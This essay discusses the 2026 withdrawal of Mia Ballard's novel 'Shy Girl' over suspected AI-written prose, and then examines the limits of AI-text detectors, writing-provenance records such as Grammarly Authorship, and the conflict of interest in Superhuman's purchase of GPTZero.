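In March 2026, Hachette canceled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and withdrew the British one. Readers had complained online that the prose looked AI-generated, and *The New York Times* had asked the publisher about it. Ballard, who had first self-published the novel, denied writing it with AI and said an acquaintance hired to edit the self-published version had used it.

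If that is true, Ballard approved the words and had to answer for them without writing all of them or knowing where they came from. Even an accurate detector can't settle such a dispute, because it estimates whether a model wrote a passage, not who asked the model to. An author could truthfully deny using a model even though their book contains generated sentences.

Detectors also flag some human writing, and a wrongly accused writer has to prove they didn't use AI. Friedman describes an author who couldn't do so even with 11 drafts. Robbins and Blundell worry that suspicion will make readers less willing to look for meaning in anyone's work, including that of people who avoid AI. They add that students who write their own essays risk a false accusation and have to compete with students who use AI.

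Cases like *Shy Girl* show that a major publisher can accept and print a novel and only later doubt who wrote it, but they don't show how often this happens. A generated novel that nobody suspects never becomes a case, and neither does a false suspicion that an editor quietly drops. Cases with a well-known publisher or an angry author also get more publicity. To estimate how often publishers miss generated novels or wrongly suspect authors, researchers would need a random sample of manuscripts and reliable information about how each one was written.

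### Records of how a text was written

A provenance record is a log of how someone wrote a document. Grammarly Authorship, introduced in 2024, keeps one as a person writes, recording which words they typed, which they pasted and which an AI tool generated or changed. The writer can then share a report that includes a replay of the writing process.

Suppose the record for a 1,200-word essay shows 900 typed words, 200 pasted words and 100 generated ones. The student may have retyped some of the 900 from a chatbot on their phone, and the 200 pasted words may come from the student's own notes. The record is still better evidence than the finished essay because false starts and half-deleted sentences are harder to fake than a final text, though software could learn to fake them too.

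The writer has to turn the record on before starting, so it can't help someone accused over an old manuscript. It also covers only the work people do in programs it can monitor. In Ballard's case, a record of the first draft would not have shown an editor's later changes. Some writers may also not want a teacher or an employer to see their early attempts. If such records become common, people may treat a refusal to share one as a sign of guilt.

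Records like this mainly show who produced the words, but they don't show whether the writer thought about a generated sentence before keeping it, or whether the idea for the essay came from a chatbot the day before.

Grammarly also sells tools that create the need for such proof, including its text generator and its humanizer. Washenko called the purchase of GPTZero by Superhuman (formerly Grammarly) in June 2026 an "odd-seeming move" for a seller of AI writing tools. The detection service had more than 19 million users, according to *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* (Riehl, 2026). Superhuman already had a detector, but said that detectors often disagree and that GPTZero's expertise would give a more reliable picture. Mehrotra said the aim was to make confidence in content "the default for writers and consumers".

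This explanation has some merit. A company that runs the editor can record what its own assistant wrote, which is more reliable than guessing from the finished text. It also has reason to keep its detector accurate, since universities won't pay for one they don't trust.

But Superhuman can profit from both sides of a dispute, because a stricter detector gives honest writers a reason to buy proof of their work and dishonest ones a reason to buy a humanizer. It could also lose money by improving the detector, since a humanizer would be much less attractive if the detector recognized humanized text perfectly. None of this shows that Superhuman has adjusted its detector to suit its other products. Outsiders could check by having several companies' assistants and humanizers produce text from the same drafts, then running the results through GPTZero and independent detectors. If GPTZero missed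 Grammarly's text more often than competitors' text, and the independent detectors didn't, customers would have good reason to worry.
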